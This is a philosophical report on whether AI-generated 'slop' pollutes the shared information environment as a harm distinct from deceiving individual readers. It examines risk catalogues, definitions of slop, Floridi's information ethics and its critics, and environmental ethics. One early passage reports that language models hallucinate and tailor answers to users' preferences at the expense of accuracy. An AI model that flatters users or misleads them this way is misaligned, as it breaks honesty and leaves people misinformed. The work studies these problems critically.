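# Is polluting the shared information environment a distinct harm from AI systems?

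## What is said to be polluted, and what would make the harm distinct

The information environment is all the reports, records, signals and channels from which people in a society learn things. It includes newspapers, scientific journals, court filings, product reviews, search results, weather warnings and the photographs that relatives send one another. Nobody owns all of it, and nearly everyone uses it and adds to it. In recent years AI systems have added a great deal, because they produce text, images, audio and video in volumes that no group of human writers could match. This material is usually called synthetic content, whether it is true or false.

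Critics often call synthetic content pollution. A factory that empties waste into a river harms the people who drink the water. It may also harm people who never touch the water, such as those who made a living selling the fish. Some environmental philosophers hold that it also harms the river itself. Synthetic content clearly harms some of the people it misleads, but it is much less clear whether it also harms people it does not mislead, or could harm something that is not a person.

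Ordinary discussion of the subject shifts between these possibilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks, begins its passage on "information environments" with benefits, such as making medicine and public health easier to understand. It then warns that AI-generated information at scale may lower the quality of what is available. Yet it treats this decline as a danger to human autonomy, because bad information distorts how people form beliefs and values and interferes with their reasoning.

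### Three complaints

People may object that synthetic content is false, that it is empty, or that it hides where it came from. These complaints overlap in practice, but each can be true without the others.

Falsehood is the most familiar form of pollution. Language models sometimes make false statements, known as hallucinations, and often fit their answers to users' stated preferences at the expense of accuracy. Someone who believes these inaccurate answers is worse informed and may act on them.

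Content can be accurate and still be empty or redundant. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) uses the term "epistemic pollution" for items in the scientific record that look like legitimate contributions but that nobody can rely on. The term includes negligent and low-effort work that is not fraudulent.

Another concern is content that passes for human work. In *The unwritten and the unread*, the law professor Matthew Sag points out that a personal letter conveys care partly through the time its writer spent on it. On that reasoning, a machine-written letter that the sender passes off as their own gives a false impression even if every sentence in it is true.

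AI-generated text can do harm without being false or fooling anyone, as happened at the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*. Solove (2026), in *What's AI Slop?*, quotes the journalist Max Reed's account. In late 2022 the magazine's founder, Neil Clarke, began to receive stories written by the chatbot ChatGPT, dozens of them versions of one plot in which three scientists save a ruined Earth. Fiction is not false in the relevant sense, and Clarke found the stories fairly easy to recognise. But recognising them meant reading thousands of submissions. In February 2023 he closed the magazine to new work for a time, so authors who had never used a chatbot could not submit their stories there either.

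Human writing can also be empty. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025), annotators marked parts of a news article by a human writer as verbose, vague or repetitive, the same faults that readers complain of in machine prose.

In this report, misleading someone means causing them to believe something false, including about who or what made the thing they are reading. Content that hides its origin therefore misleads a reader if and only if the reader forms a false belief about that origin.

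### A separate entry in the catalogue of risks

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database of the dangers that researchers and official bodies have attributed to AI, lists pollution of the information environment as a separate risk. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, drew 1,612 risks from 65 existing classifications and sorted them into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The database has since grown to more than 1,700 risks from 74 sources, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* The database's misinformation domain has two entries. Entry 3.1, "False or misleading information", covers AI systems that inadvertently give people inaccurate beliefs, and the physical, emotional or material harm that follows when people act on those beliefs. Entry 3.2 is "Pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus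 reality".

In entry 3.2, Slattery and colleagues describe a chain of effects that begins with AI systems tailoring what each person sees, more closely and less visibly than older recommendation algorithms did. People end up in "filter bubbles", where most of the news and opinion they see fits what they already believe, and different groups form very different views of what is true or important. Misleading material such as clickbait can also make people distrust information and institutions in general. As people lose a shared understanding of the world, social solidarity weakens, hostility to opposing views grows, and a society finds it harder to discuss problems like climate change or public health.

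The database's one-sentence definition is narrower than the entry's title. It refers to highly personalised misinformation, so it would seem to exclude large numbers of accurate but useless pages. The records under the entry cover more. One of them, which PromptRiskDB's *Degraded and homogenised information environments* reproduces, comes from a 2024 work on AI assistants by Gabriel and colleagues. They worry that spam and low-quality synthetic content could erode the "digital knowledge commons", the stock of knowledge open to everyone on the web. A separate entry, 6.3, covers another part of the complaint, that people will value human skill less and culture will grow more uniform once AI-made work is everywhere.

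A separate category in a catalogue of risks is weak evidence of a separate harm. Slattery and colleagues placed each risk in the category that fitted it best, and categories chosen that way can overlap. The category for information pollution is also small, with about 1% of the risks, drawn from 16% of the source documents, compared with 3% and 37% for false or misleading information. Slattery and colleagues also describe a chain of effects in which every step is something that happens to people.

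The same goes for a later attempt to rank the entries. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate each of the 24 risks over three rounds, in which the experts could see one another's anonymous reasons and revise their ratings. False information was among the five risks rated most severe, but pollution was not. Still, the panel gave all 24 risks, including pollution, more than a 5% chance of catastrophic results within five years, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. Catastrophic results included, for example, over a million deaths or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. The scale covered physical, economic, social and institutional harm, but did not directly include harm to anything non-human. Experts could therefore record the view that pollution damaged social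 trust, but not the view that it damaged the information environment for its own sake.

### What counts as slop

Much of the recent argument uses the blunter word "slop", which meant soft mud in the 1700s and later came to mean anything of little value. The software developer Simon Willison helped to fix its present sense in *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content* (Willison, 2024), which compares the word with "spam". Plenty of advertising isn't spam, and plenty of what people make with AI isn't slop. The term fits only material that is "mindlessly generated and thrust upon someone who didn't ask for it". Willison's example was an AI-generated travel guide on a Microsoft site that recommended the Ottawa Food Bank to tourists. Willison uses language models all the time and objects only to people publishing output they have not reviewed.

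Merriam-Webster made "slop" its word of the year for 2025, defining it as "digital content of low quality" that someone produces with AI, usually in quantity (Fortune, *The word of the year is slop, Merriam-Webster says*, 2025). This definition describes the product, whereas Willison described a way of treating other people. MINT Research's literature review *AI Slop* notes that the definition leaves out whether anyone wanted the content and gives no standard for judging its quality low.

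Others doubt that a strict definition is possible. In *Why Slop Matters*, Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2025) offer three properties that typical cases of slop share, though not every case has all of them. Slop has superficial competence, meaning a polish that would normally take skill but little substance underneath. It involves asymmetric effort, because making it takes far less work than it would have taken without AI. It is also mass-producible. Kommers and colleagues reject treating slop simply as pollution. They argue that people want more content than humans can supply, especially on subjects too narrow to justify a human author's effort, and that critics have been wrong about "low" culture before, as when Clement Greenberg dismissed Norman Rockwell and Tin Pan Alley songs as kitsch in 1939. Nishal, Sax and Kieslich (2026), in *Why AI Slop Matters, but Not Like That*, reply that this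 defence neglects the social and technical setting in which slop circulates. The reply has some force, because one person's enjoyment of a video does not show how a feed full of such videos affects everyone else who uses it.

The most developed proposal comes from two law professors at Boston University. Silbey and Hartzog, in *AI Slop*, a draft from September 2026, define slop as the output of a probabilistic automated system, made with little exertion, that "asymmetrically burdens recipients and tends to degrade cultural domains". The definition has three parts:

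- negligible exertion: how little thought, revision and judgment the sender put in;
- asymmetrical imposition: how far the recipient has to make up the shortfall, by rereading, filling gaps and correcting mistakes that the sender could have caught;
- domain degradation: whether output of this kind, at scale and over time, damages the field it enters.

Each part comes in degrees, so an item can be more or less sloppy. Silbey and Hartzog say slop can harm a domain in three ways. It floods the domain and makes wanted work harder to find; it devalues human effort and weakens the assumption that people are sincere; and it introduces errors.

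The test deliberately leaves out quality. ComplexDiscovery's *Law professors propose a three-part test for what counts as AI slop* (2026) explains that a definition based on quality would include every clumsy first draft but exclude polished reports that nobody is prepared to stand behind. A clumsy draft burdens no one if its author keeps it private. A polished report that nobody checked may burden readers more than an obviously bad one, since they have to read it closely to find that out. The test also excludes some rough output, such as automatic earthquake alerts. These meet the first two conditions, because they take almost no human effort and leave recipients to cope with mistakes, but not the third, because they leave earth science no worse off and may improve it.

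Sag finds this example awkward for the definition. If degradation of the domain separates slop from a useful alert, one must be able to recognise degradation before judging whether the use was good or bad, and the draft offers little help with that. Sag adds that degradation builds up from many contributions, so an individual author may be badly placed to see it. Both objections seem right, and the circularity would defeat any inquiry into whether slop does harm, because the definition already assumes that it does. The problem goes away if slop means synthetic content that is made in quantity with little effort and put before people who did not ask for it, since this definition leaves open whether slop harms anyone.

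Silbey and Hartzog's test still helps show where the disagreement lies. Asymmetrical imposition is a burden on individuals. Much of it is the time and money people spend checking material that its producer did not check, which could be called the verification burden. Domain degradation is damage to something many people share. That damage may be only the sum of the burdens on individuals, or it may be something more.

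### Harm, wrong and what is left after subtraction

To harm someone or something is to make it worse off by setting back one of its interests. To wrong someone is to breach a duty owed to them. The two often go together, but they can occur separately. A baker who opens a better shop across the street may harm the old baker without wronging anyone, and a nurse who reads a neighbour's medical file out of curiosity wrongs the neighbour even if the neighbour is never worse off for it. An AI developer could likewise harm older reference services without wronging anyone, by offering an honest and accurate service that draws readers away from them.

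A moral patient is something that can be wronged. We have duties *to* moral patients, but our duties can also *concern* many other things. A museum guard, for example, has duties concerning a vase but owes them to the museum and its visitors rather than to the vase. Adults and children are moral patients on almost any view, and most people would add at least some animals. The philosopher Luciano Floridi has proposed a much longer list that includes information itself.

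A person-centred account holds that every harm or wrong is ultimately a harm or wrong to some person or persons. Its supporters can still say that a company damaged a newspaper archive, a language or the public's trust in science, as long as they add that the damage matters because of what it does to people, who may be numerous, unidentified or not yet born.

Pollution is a distinct harm if a body of synthetic content harms anyone or anything other than the people it misled. Otherwise, pollution is another name for a large number of deceptions. The harm is weakly distinct if it falls on other people, and strongly distinct if it falls on no person at all. A person-centred account can accept weak distinctness but not strong distinctness.

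The subtraction excludes every reader who was deceived by even one page, along with anything that reader lost in other ways, so any remainder is likely to understate how far the damage spread. A distinct harm could also be trivial compared with the ordinary harm of a single successful fraud. Even a strongly distinct harm would not by itself be a wrong, because showing that a thing can be worse off does not show that anyone owes it a duty.

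### Four test cases

Real examples mix all of this together, so it helps to have some that do not.

- Case A: an AI system puts a million false pages online, and nobody ever reads them.
- Case B: one page deceives one reader.
- Case C: no page ever deceives a particular reader, but that reader can no longer rely on true reports.
- Case D: a flood of accurate, redundant pages buries better ones.

Unread falsehoods can still reach people indirectly, because search engines index pages that no human visits and AI developers collect them to train new models. Case A therefore needs the assumption that none of this happens and that storing the pages uses negligible resources. Anyone who still finds a harm here is committed to strong distinctness, because the harm falls on no person. Finding no harm counts against the idea that false information is bad wherever it exists, but it does not rule out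 strong distinctness. One could hold that the information environment has interests that unread pages do not affect, much as a sealed barrel of waste does not affect a river. One could also blame the publisher for risking that someone would read the pages, though that is a complaint on behalf of possible readers.

Case B is the baseline. Suppose the page gives the wrong dose of a medicine and the reader follows it. Everyone agrees that this harms the reader, but it is an open question whether it harms anything else. If the reader's loss is the only harm here, and cases C and D turn out to involve none, then there is no distinct harm to explain. But if something else is harmed even in this case, then a single false page is enough to cause that further harm.

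In case C, a genuine video shows a flood in the next valley, but convincing fakes are common, so the reader withholds judgment and learns of the danger too late. The reader holds no false belief. The suspicion has to be reasonable, because otherwise one could say that the fakes had misled the reader about how far to trust videos. If the reader is harmed, the case supports weak distinctness, because the person who loses out was not misled. Someone who rejects this conclusion would have to say that missing out on a true belief does not set back an interest, or that the loss is part of the harm of deceiving other people. *Modeling Misinformation as a Commons Problem* (2026) assumes that the loss is a distinct harm when it treats trust as a shared stock that misinformation depletes.

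In case D, suppose that nothing on the pages is false and that each one is clearly labeled as machine-written. If there is a harm, it falls on people who search longer or settle for something worse, and on the writers whose pages they never find. That harm would again be weakly distinct, and it would show that pollution does not require falsehood. Sag's remark about academic publishing lends some support to this, since he says that institutions built for a certain volume of work may be overwhelmed by a sudden increase even if some of the new work is good. If there is no harm, the complaint is limited to deception and its effects on trust. Kommers and colleagues give a reason to take that possibility seriously, which is that a page that is redundant for one reader may be what another was looking for.

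Cases C and D cannot establish strong distinctness, whatever we conclude about them, because each includes a person whose own loss would be enough to explain why the case seems bad. Only case A has no people in it, so a theory that gives information moral standing of its own has to be tested against that case first.

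## The theory that information itself can be wronged

*Information ethics* (Floridi, 1999) proposes that everything that exists is a moral patient, including not just people and animals but also paintings, stones, databases and web pages. If the theory is right, someone who fills the web with false pages might wrong the web itself, even if nobody reads them.

Floridi wanted a foundation for computer ethics and did not have machine-written text in mind. The field then dealt with hacking, privacy and software theft, and he thought most philosophers took it no more seriously than an ethics of carpentry. He argued that established moral theories had trouble with its cases. Kantian ethics, for example, seemed ill suited to computer crimes with no obvious human victim.

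### Starting from the thing acted on

Any action involves an agent, who acts, and a patient, which the action affects. Virtue ethicists focus on the agent's character. Consequentialists judge the action by its results, and Kantians judge it by the principle behind it. Medical and environmental ethics often begin with the patient. A forester, for example, might first ask what is good for the forest and use the answer to decide what people may do in it. Floridi extends this patient-oriented approach beyond living things. He asks what is good for "an information entity and the infosphere in general", where the infosphere is all information entities, their processes and their relations.

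Floridi thinks we can describe anything as an information entity (or information object), not just texts and files. An information entity is a bundle of data together with the ways it behaves. His later paper, *On the Intrinsic Value of Information Objects and the Infosphere*, explains the idea with a chess pawn. A pawn has data, such as its colour and square, and rules for how it moves and captures. If the wooden piece goes missing, a cork will do, because the players need only the data and the rules.

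Floridi describes things at different levels of abstraction, each of which is a choice of which features to observe. We can describe one person, Mary, as that individual, as a woman, as a human being, as an animal, as a living thing or as a physical body. Each successive description leaves out more about Mary and applies to more things. At the most abstract level, Mary is an information object, as is everything else. Floridi claims that being an information object is enough for some moral worth, though he does not claim that Mary is only an information object.

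In the 1999 paper, Floridi gives every information object a right to persist as it is and a right to flourish, meaning to improve and enrich what it is. Both rights give way to weightier moral reasons. Objects still differ in worth, and he ranks highest the beings that can understand the infosphere and deliberately improve it, including humans, gods and "full-AI robots".

### Entropy and the four laws

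What is bad for the infosphere is entropy. Physicists use that word for a measure of disorder in matter and energy, and the mathematician Claude Shannon used it for a measure of uncertainty in messages. Floridi means a loss of form, pattern, difference or content, as when someone burns the only copy of a book. The paper on intrinsic value describes it as the "destruction, pollution and depletion" of information objects. Put as instructions, his four laws are:

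- Law 0: do not cause entropy in the infosphere.
- Law 1: prevent entropy in the infosphere.
- Law 2: remove entropy from the infosphere.
- Law 3: promote the welfare of information by extending its quantity, improving its quality and enriching its variety.

The laws are ranked, so an action is worse the lower the number of the law it breaks, and causing entropy is the most serious failing. An action deserves unreserved praise only if it causes no entropy and satisfies at least one of the other laws. Few actions meet both conditions. Most good actions cause some entropy but leave the infosphere in a better state than before. Judging this seems to call for a calculation, though Floridi doubts that anyone could really do it.

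He also lists 27 features that make the infosphere, or some region of it, go well, and names a corresponding kind of entropy for most of them. Several of these kinds of entropy match familiar complaints about synthetic content.

| Feature | Matching entropy | An example from synthetic content |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Inaccuracy | A page gives the wrong dose of a medicine |
| Authenticity | Inauthenticity | A chatbot's letter goes out as the sender's own |
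| Reliability | Unreliability | A reference site is right so erratically that nobody can depend on it |
| Accessibility | Inaccessibility | A good page sinks to the fortieth screen of search results |
| Absence of useless redundancy | Redundancy | A thousand sites carry the same recipe in different words |

This list includes the complaints that synthetic content is false, that it is empty and that it hides its origin. It also includes the burying of good pages, which can happen without deceiving anyone.

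### The argument for counting everything

The main argument is in the paper on intrinsic value, where Floridi starts from Kant's view that only rational beings have moral worth in themselves. Suppose that Mary is born brain-dead and will never be able to reason. Most people still think that doctors may not simply help themselves to Mary's organs as if no moral question arose. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

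1. Human beings who lack reason, and have no prospect of it, still deserve some moral respect, so reason cannot be the only ground for respect.
2. Feeling and life are the next candidates, and they bring in animals and other organisms.
3. Some things that are not alive deserve respect too. Floridi's examples include Hector's corpse in the *Iliad*, rocks that a geologists' code forbids people to deface with paint, the giant Buddhas of Bamiyan, and the oral traditions that UNESCO protects.
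4. The least that all these things share is that they are information objects.
5. Being an information object is therefore enough for a minimal intrinsic value, and everything has it.

Brey (2008), in *Do We Have Moral Duties Towards Information Objects?*, agrees that moral concern should extend beyond human beings, and that even some lifeless things deserve respect. But he denies that respect implies intrinsic value. We respect a neighbour's hammer because it is useful to the neighbour, and a lover's gift because of what it means to the person who received it. People may respect a rock for the sake of future generations, or a temple for what it means to a nation. Floridi himself accepts that a piece of cloth can deserve respect as a flag without having any special value as cloth. The examples in step 3 could all be cases of respect without intrinsic value.

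Even if they are not, step 5 does not follow from step 4. A feature that all valuable things share may do nothing to make them valuable. Every prize-winning novel contains verbs, for example, but containing verbs is not enough to win a prize. Brey also asks why all valuable things should have value for the same reason, when organisms, rocks and heritage objects could each have value for a different one.

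In *Information Ethics*, a set of replies to critics, Floridi (2008) answered that Brey had the argument backwards. Floridi holds that things deserve respect because they have intrinsic value. He never argued the reverse, since a thing could deserve respect for some other reason. He supports the claim about value by shifting the burden of proof. Since we have no good argument that any existing thing lacks intrinsic value, we should respect it until someone gives us one. Brey had demanded good reasons before we start valuing new things. Floridi thinks this caution makes sense before we start hating something, but not before we start loving it, and he points out that people once refused to value slaves, women and foreigners.

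If this reply is right and deserving respect is no evidence of intrinsic value, the examples of the rocks and the Buddhas no longer support the conclusion, and only the argument about the burden of proof is left. That argument is not enough, because a duty to a web page limits what people may do to it, and those people can fairly ask for a reason. The historical comparison with slaves and women is also weaker than it looks, because their lives went badly when others ignored their interests, and nobody has shown that a stone or a web page has a life that can go badly.

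Using Mary as the starting point is also a problem. Himma (2004), in *There's something about Mary*, concluded that the arguments were insufficient and that the thesis clashed with ordinary moral intuitions. Himma notes that people usually treat a stillborn child with more reverence than a miscarried fetus, and either with more reverence than a rock. As information objects, all three have the same standing. Something else about them must explain the difference in treatment, and once we know what it is, we no longer need the theory to explain why Mary matters.

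### The boy in the dumping ground

The 1999 paper supports the same conclusion with a story about a boy playing in a dumping ground full of abandoned cars. Nobody else goes there, and nobody will ever want to use anything in it. The boy breaks the cars' windscreens and lights by throwing stones with some skill, and enjoys himself enormously. Floridi expects most of us to feel that the boy should not be doing this, and to call it vandalism.

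It is surprisingly hard to explain why the boy is wrong to smash the cars. For a consequentialist, he seems to be making the world slightly better, since he is happy and nobody suffers. Nothing alive among the cars needs protecting, and the place is still a dump. Kant's ethics doesn't rule the game out either, because the boy isn't using anyone merely as a means and would gladly let everyone else play by the same rule. Virtue ethics comes closest, because smashing things might make him a worse person, but it might not, and Floridi thinks we only predict that effect because we already disapprove of the game. His own explanation is that the boy shows the cars no respect and pointlessly increases entropy.

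To test whether the boy wrongs the cars, suppose a hailstorm breaks the same windscreens. The cars lose just as much of their form, yet few people would think anything regrettable had happened. On Floridi's theory something slightly bad has happened, because a process can be bad without anyone intending it. If we disapprove only when the boy breaks the windscreens, we are probably disapproving of him. Floridi's own explanation supports this, since he says we blame the boy's "lack of care".

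Virtue ethics also has a better answer than the one Floridi considers. Delight in smashing things may be a fault whatever it leads to, just as gloating over a stranger's bad luck is a fault even if the stranger never finds out. Floridi could ask why this delight is a fault unless the things destroyed matter. One answer is that such things matter to somebody in nearly every other case, and a person who cares about others does not easily drop the habit of looking after things, even when nobody will need them.

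The story would not settle case A even if the boy did wrong the cars, because he destroys the form of existing things, while someone who puts a million unread false pages online adds new objects without destroying any.

### What the laws imply for synthetic content

In case A, Law 3 seems to favour the new pages because they increase the quantity of information. But they are inaccurate, and inaccuracy is on Floridi's list of kinds of entropy, so publishing them also seems to break Law 0. Much depends on whether we judge the web as a whole or page by page. The web as a whole is less accurate than before, because a smaller share of its pages is true, but no existing page has become any worse.

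The paper on intrinsic value treats entropy as damage to information objects. This favours judging things one by one, since the unread pages damage no such objects. Floridi also imagines two worlds that are identical except that one has lost a unique database. He says the world with the database is slightly better, just because it contains more. For case A, we can compare a world that contains the million false pages with an otherwise identical world that doesn't. By the same reasoning, the world with the false pages is better.

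Floridi could reply that a page's falsehood removes more value than its existence adds, but he offers no way to compare the two. He would have a firmer answer for pages that contradict themselves, because he treats a contradiction as total entropy, but most false statements don't contradict themselves. So even a theory that makes information a moral patient does not clearly imply a wrong in case A, and on one natural reading it implies an improvement.

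The laws give a clearer result in case D, where accurate and honestly labelled pages bury better ones. Redundancy is a kind of entropy, and so is the inaccessibility of the buried pages. The flood of new pages adds quantity, but it may reduce variety if they mostly resemble one another. Law 0 therefore counts against the flood even though the pages are accurate.

Even on this theory, however, the harm in case D seems to be a harm to people. A page is hard to find only for someone who might look for it, and whether a copy is useless depends on what somebody could use it for. If nobody were left to read or search, case D would be a large store of accurate pages, some better than others, and nothing in the theory would make that regrettable.

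Deleting a false page also needs a justification, because on this theory the page is itself an information object with a right to persist. Law 2 usually provides one, since it tells us to remove entropy, and a page that gives patients the wrong dose does far more damage than deleting it would. But Floridi also holds that objects can at worst be worthless. Only what he calls messages, meaning actions and processes that affect other things, can be so bad that we ought to get rid of them. A page that misleads readers is part of such a process and a page nobody reads is not, so the harmless pages of case A have a stronger claim to stay online than the dangerous page of case B. That claim is very weak, and storage costs would normally override it, but case A assumes that these costs are negligible.

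In practice, the theory favours correction over deletion. According to Floridi, one way to deal with a bad message is to change it so that it is no longer bad, and the 1999 list of features includes "correctability". A prominent correction on a false page would address the inaccuracy without removing the page. Scientific journals similarly mark papers as retracted but leave them online, though they do so for the sake of readers.

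Floridi also says that our first duty is to try to understand before we act. Anyone who publishes machine-written text without reading it neglects that duty. Willison makes a similar complaint about slop, without supposing that text has rights.

### Interests, toxic waste and spam

Himma holds that a thing has moral standing only if somebody owes it a duty, and that valuing the thing is not enough. People value happiness for its own sake, but nobody owes anything to happiness. In the same way, people may value information for its own sake while owing duties only to one another. Himma thinks successful arguments for widening moral concern have to build on something most of us already accept. Peter Singer argued that a mouse has an interest in not being kicked because it can suffer. Paul Taylor argued that every living thing has a good of its own, so events can be good or bad for it even if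 it feels nothing.

In the paper on intrinsic value, Floridi tries to extend Taylor's argument. He suggests that "benefit" and "harm" apply to things with goals, and that "enhancement" and "damage" are the more general terms. Since anything that exists can be damaged, he argues, anything that exists can have a good of its own. Himma objects that this assumes what it was supposed to prove, because Floridi hasn't shown that damage matters morally when the damaged thing has no goals. That seems right. A scratch damages a stone, but it is hard to see how it makes things worse for the stone, and the same is true of damage to a page.

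Himma's second objection is that nobody could break the four laws. He takes an information object to be a set of true statements describing a thing. Such a set is abstract, as numbers are, so nobody can destroy it. Floridi's 2008 replies do not discuss Himma, but they contain an answer to this point. By information, Floridi means something like a pattern in things, not a description of them. A boy who smashes a windscreen destroys its pattern. But this does not show that the windscreen had an interest in keeping its pattern.

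Floridi (2009), in *Understanding Information Ethics*, later compared the world to property held in a legal trust. Past and present generations are the donors, living agents are the trustees, and all present and future agents and patients are the beneficiaries. Trustees owe duties to beneficiaries, so on this analogy pages and stones could be owed duties. But a beneficiary has to be able to benefit, and whether a stone can benefit is the question in dispute.

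Brey's most vivid objection is that the theory gives everything equal value. If things have value simply as information objects, a work of Shakespeare is worth no more than a piece of pulp fiction, and a human being is worth no more than a vat of toxic waste. Floridi can say that some things have additional worth for other reasons, but those reasons lie outside information ethics. Brey concludes that the theory offers very little guidance, or the wrong kind.

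Floridi replied that everything can have some value without having the same value, just as all physical things take up space without being the same size. He compared information ethics to environmental ethics, which values all life and still treats culling as a duty in some circumstances. In the 2009 replies, he added that the more something contributes to the welfare of the infosphere, the more respect it deserves, so people must destroy a dangerous virus for the sake of everything else.

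This answers the charge of strict equality but not the complaint about guidance, which the philosopher Tony Doyle has also pressed. When Brey raised it, Floridi answered that a few robust general principles are a great help with complicated practical questions. But to use them to rank a false page, a dull but accurate page and a good essay, we need to know what each contributes to the welfare of the infosphere, and that was already unclear in case A. Floridi says such judgements call for practical wisdom. Most moral judgements do, but here it is hard to see what a wise person could consider except what the pages do for people.

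Floridi's replies also seem to conflict with the 1999 paper, where he says that causing entropy is sometimes inevitable but never justified. If we sometimes have a duty to destroy things, as he said in 2008, then we sometimes have a duty to do what is never justified. The two claims may be compatible if doing one's duty can involve doing something bad. He seems willing to accept this, since he later describes a good life as one in which we do more good than evil, rather than no evil at all.

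Floridi quotes Rafael Capurro, another philosopher of information, as saying that the four laws conflict with deleting viruses, spam and other useless information. Floridi answered that Capurro had confused Floridi's notion of entropy with Shannon's. In information ethics, he said, entropy is a metaphysical term for "Non-Being, or Nothingness", and the infosphere is everything that exists, considered as information.

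Even with Shannon set aside, deleting a spam message ends its existence and so still needs to be justified. Setting him aside also makes the theory less relevant to pollution. In 2009 Floridi stressed that by information objects he means all entities understood in a certain way, rather than news, emails or encyclopaedia entries. An email then counts in the same way as a stone, but a stone cannot be inaccurate or inauthentic. The features that made the theory look well suited to synthetic content belong to reports, records and signals, and therefore to the information environment, which is only a small part of Floridi's infosphere. The theory's breadth limits what it can tell us about what is wrong with false or empty pages in particular.

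Capurro also argued that value comes from the human beings who value things and is not a property of the things themselves. Floridi replied that when we value something we may be recognising a value it already had, and asked whether a person whom nobody valued would have no value. Such a person surely would have value, but their life can go well or badly whether or not anyone notices. The example therefore supports the value of beings with interests but doesn't show that pages have value.

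### Respect for the sake of persons

Brey proposes to keep information ethics' idea that many objects deserve respect but give up the idea that they all have intrinsic value. On his version, objects deserve respect because of what they are worth to someone. They may be useful, have emotional value, or stand for something, as a flag does. Their value can be actual or potential, and they can be valuable to particular people, to animals or to humanity as a whole. Brey still calls such objects moral patients, but he also says that we respect other people's property for the sake of its owners, so the duties are not really owed to the objects. Apart from its mention of animals, this is a person-centred account.

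Floridi objected that the proposal would set ethics back several decades, to the human-centred and Western outlook that environmental ethics has been trying to overcome. But a view's age is no reason to think it false, and one can accept Brey's account of web pages without deciding whether a river or a forest has standing of its own. Himma independently gives Brey's account some support by arguing that the four laws rest more securely on the value of information to people than on any standing information has of its own. He points out that property has only instrumental value, yet we have strong duties to respect other people's property, and perhaps some duty not to waste our own.

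On this account, someone who pollutes the information environment fails to respect the people it is valuable to, whether or not they were deceived. They include the author who could not send a story to *Clarkesworld* while it was closed, and the historian who will have to sort real photographs of our time from invented ones. In case D they include the searchers and the writers. The redundant pages may deserve some respect too, if there are readers who want them. A search company deciding which pages to show first would then have to weigh different people's interests, but it would not owe anything to the pages themselves.

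In case A, the pages wrong nobody. Their owner could delete them without having to justify it, unless the pages might be valuable, perhaps to someone studying the history of the web.

Accurate information can be valuable to people who do not want it. Accurate flood records, for example, are useful to a town that has lost interest in them and to the people who will live there later. So this view need not make the value of accurate information depend too much on what people happen to want. If readers gradually came to prefer entertaining falsehoods, something of value could still be lost.

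## Whether a shared environment can have interests of its own

One can reject Floridi's claim that every information object matters and still hold that the information environment as a whole matters. A forest is more than a collection of trees, and some philosophers have defended duties to forests without giving rights to stones. Philosophers have debated such duties since the early 1970s, and many of their arguments also apply to the information environment.

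### The land ethic

The American forester Aldo Leopold gave the idea its best-known form in *A Sand County Almanac* (1949). He held that people belong to one community with the soils, waters, plants and animals around them, and that an action is right if it tends to preserve the integrity, stability and beauty of that community, and wrong if it doesn't. He complained that people could ruin land without feeling ashamed. A farmer might clear the trees from a steep slope, graze cows there and let the soil wash into the shared creek, and still keep the neighbours' respect.

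A company that fills search results with pages it has never checked is much like this farmer. But conventional morality can already condemn the farmer for fouling water that other people use, as the philosopher Richard Routley pointed out in a 1973 paper reprinted in *The Ethics of the Environment* (Attfield 2008). To show that we owe something to the land itself, we need a case in which nobody lives downstream.

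J. Baird Callicott, the land ethic's main philosophical defender, based it on David Hume's view that morality comes from feelings such as sympathy and loyalty. Callicott thought these feelings evolved because they held communities together, and that they can extend to any community we recognise as our own. We learn from ecology that our community includes the land. People can feel a similar loyalty to the information environment, like the volunteers who spend their evenings removing vandalism from Wikipedia. But loyalty to something doesn't show that it has interests. Someone may work all their life to keep the Welsh language alive without thinking that its disappearance would be bad for the language itself, as opposed to its speakers.

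The land ethic also seems to put the whole ahead of its members. In 1980 Callicott judged the worth of individuals by what they contributed to the biotic community, which critics took to imply that it could be right to cull people. He later held that duties to the land add to our duties to family and fellow citizens without replacing them. Putting the health of the information environment first carries the same danger. It would count against a patient who posts a confused account of their own illness, because the post makes the web slightly less accurate. McShane (2014), in *Individualist Biocentrism vs. Holism Revisited*, notes that Western ethics associates some of the worst crimes with treating people as if only the interests of the state or a ruling class counted. A government that silenced its critics to keep the information environment healthy would make the same mistake.

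### Goals and by-products

The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1974 that only something with interests can have rights, because otherwise there is nothing to protect on its behalf. He thought interests were made up of wants, aims and drives, so a stone has none. If the same principle holds for wrongs, nobody can wrong the information environment unless it has interests.

In *On Being Morally Considerable* (1978), Kenneth Goodpaster argued that pleasure and pain evolved to help animals stay alive, so they are signs of an animal's welfare, not what its welfare consists in. This makes it easier to argue that things without feelings can have interests. An amoeba uses chemical signals to move towards food and away from danger, presumably without feeling anything. If having goals is enough for having interests, then the amoeba has interests, and perhaps larger systems do too.

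We then need to say what a goal is for something that can't intend anything. McShane explains the usual answer, which comes from the philosopher Larry Wright. On this account, the heart's function is to pump blood because our hearts do pump blood, and we have them because past hearts did too. An organism's goals are then for its parts to do what natural selection preserved them for.

In 1988 Harley Cahen argued against extending moral standing to ecosystems by distinguishing goals from by-products. People who take a short cut across a lawn wear a path that helps those who come later, but the path is a by-product of their hurry. An ecosystem's stability may likewise be a by-product of many organisms pursuing their own ends. The philosopher Holmes Rolston, who defends duties to ecosystems, gives an example that his opponents might use. Chokecherries seem to live in harmony with the red-winged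 blackbirds they feed, but the fruit is bait that the plant uses to reproduce. For stability to be a goal of the ecosystem, natural selection would have to act on whole communities of species, and Cahen found little reason in mainstream biology to think it does. Many philosophers of ecology still doubt that ecosystems have functions of this kind, according to *Why the Liberality Criterion Is Dysfunctional for Theories of Ecological Function*.

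Even error correction, the most likely candidate, is not a goal of the information environment itself. Some correction is a by-product of other goals, as when reporters expose a rival paper's mistakes to win its readers. Some is deliberate, as when editors send a manuscript to reviewers or programmers write a spam filter, but then the goal belongs to the editors or programmers.

Selection operates in the information environment, but it doesn't give that environment the right goals. Publishers copy headlines that attract clicks and drop those that don't, so on Wright's account the function of the surviving headlines is to attract clicks. If the environment's interests came from functions like this, clickbait would serve them, and a flood of slop tuned to recommendation algorithms would be a sign of health. Societies also copy one another's institutions, so there could be some selection among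 information environments. But the institutions that survive may be those that help rulers stay in power, such as censorship and propaganda.

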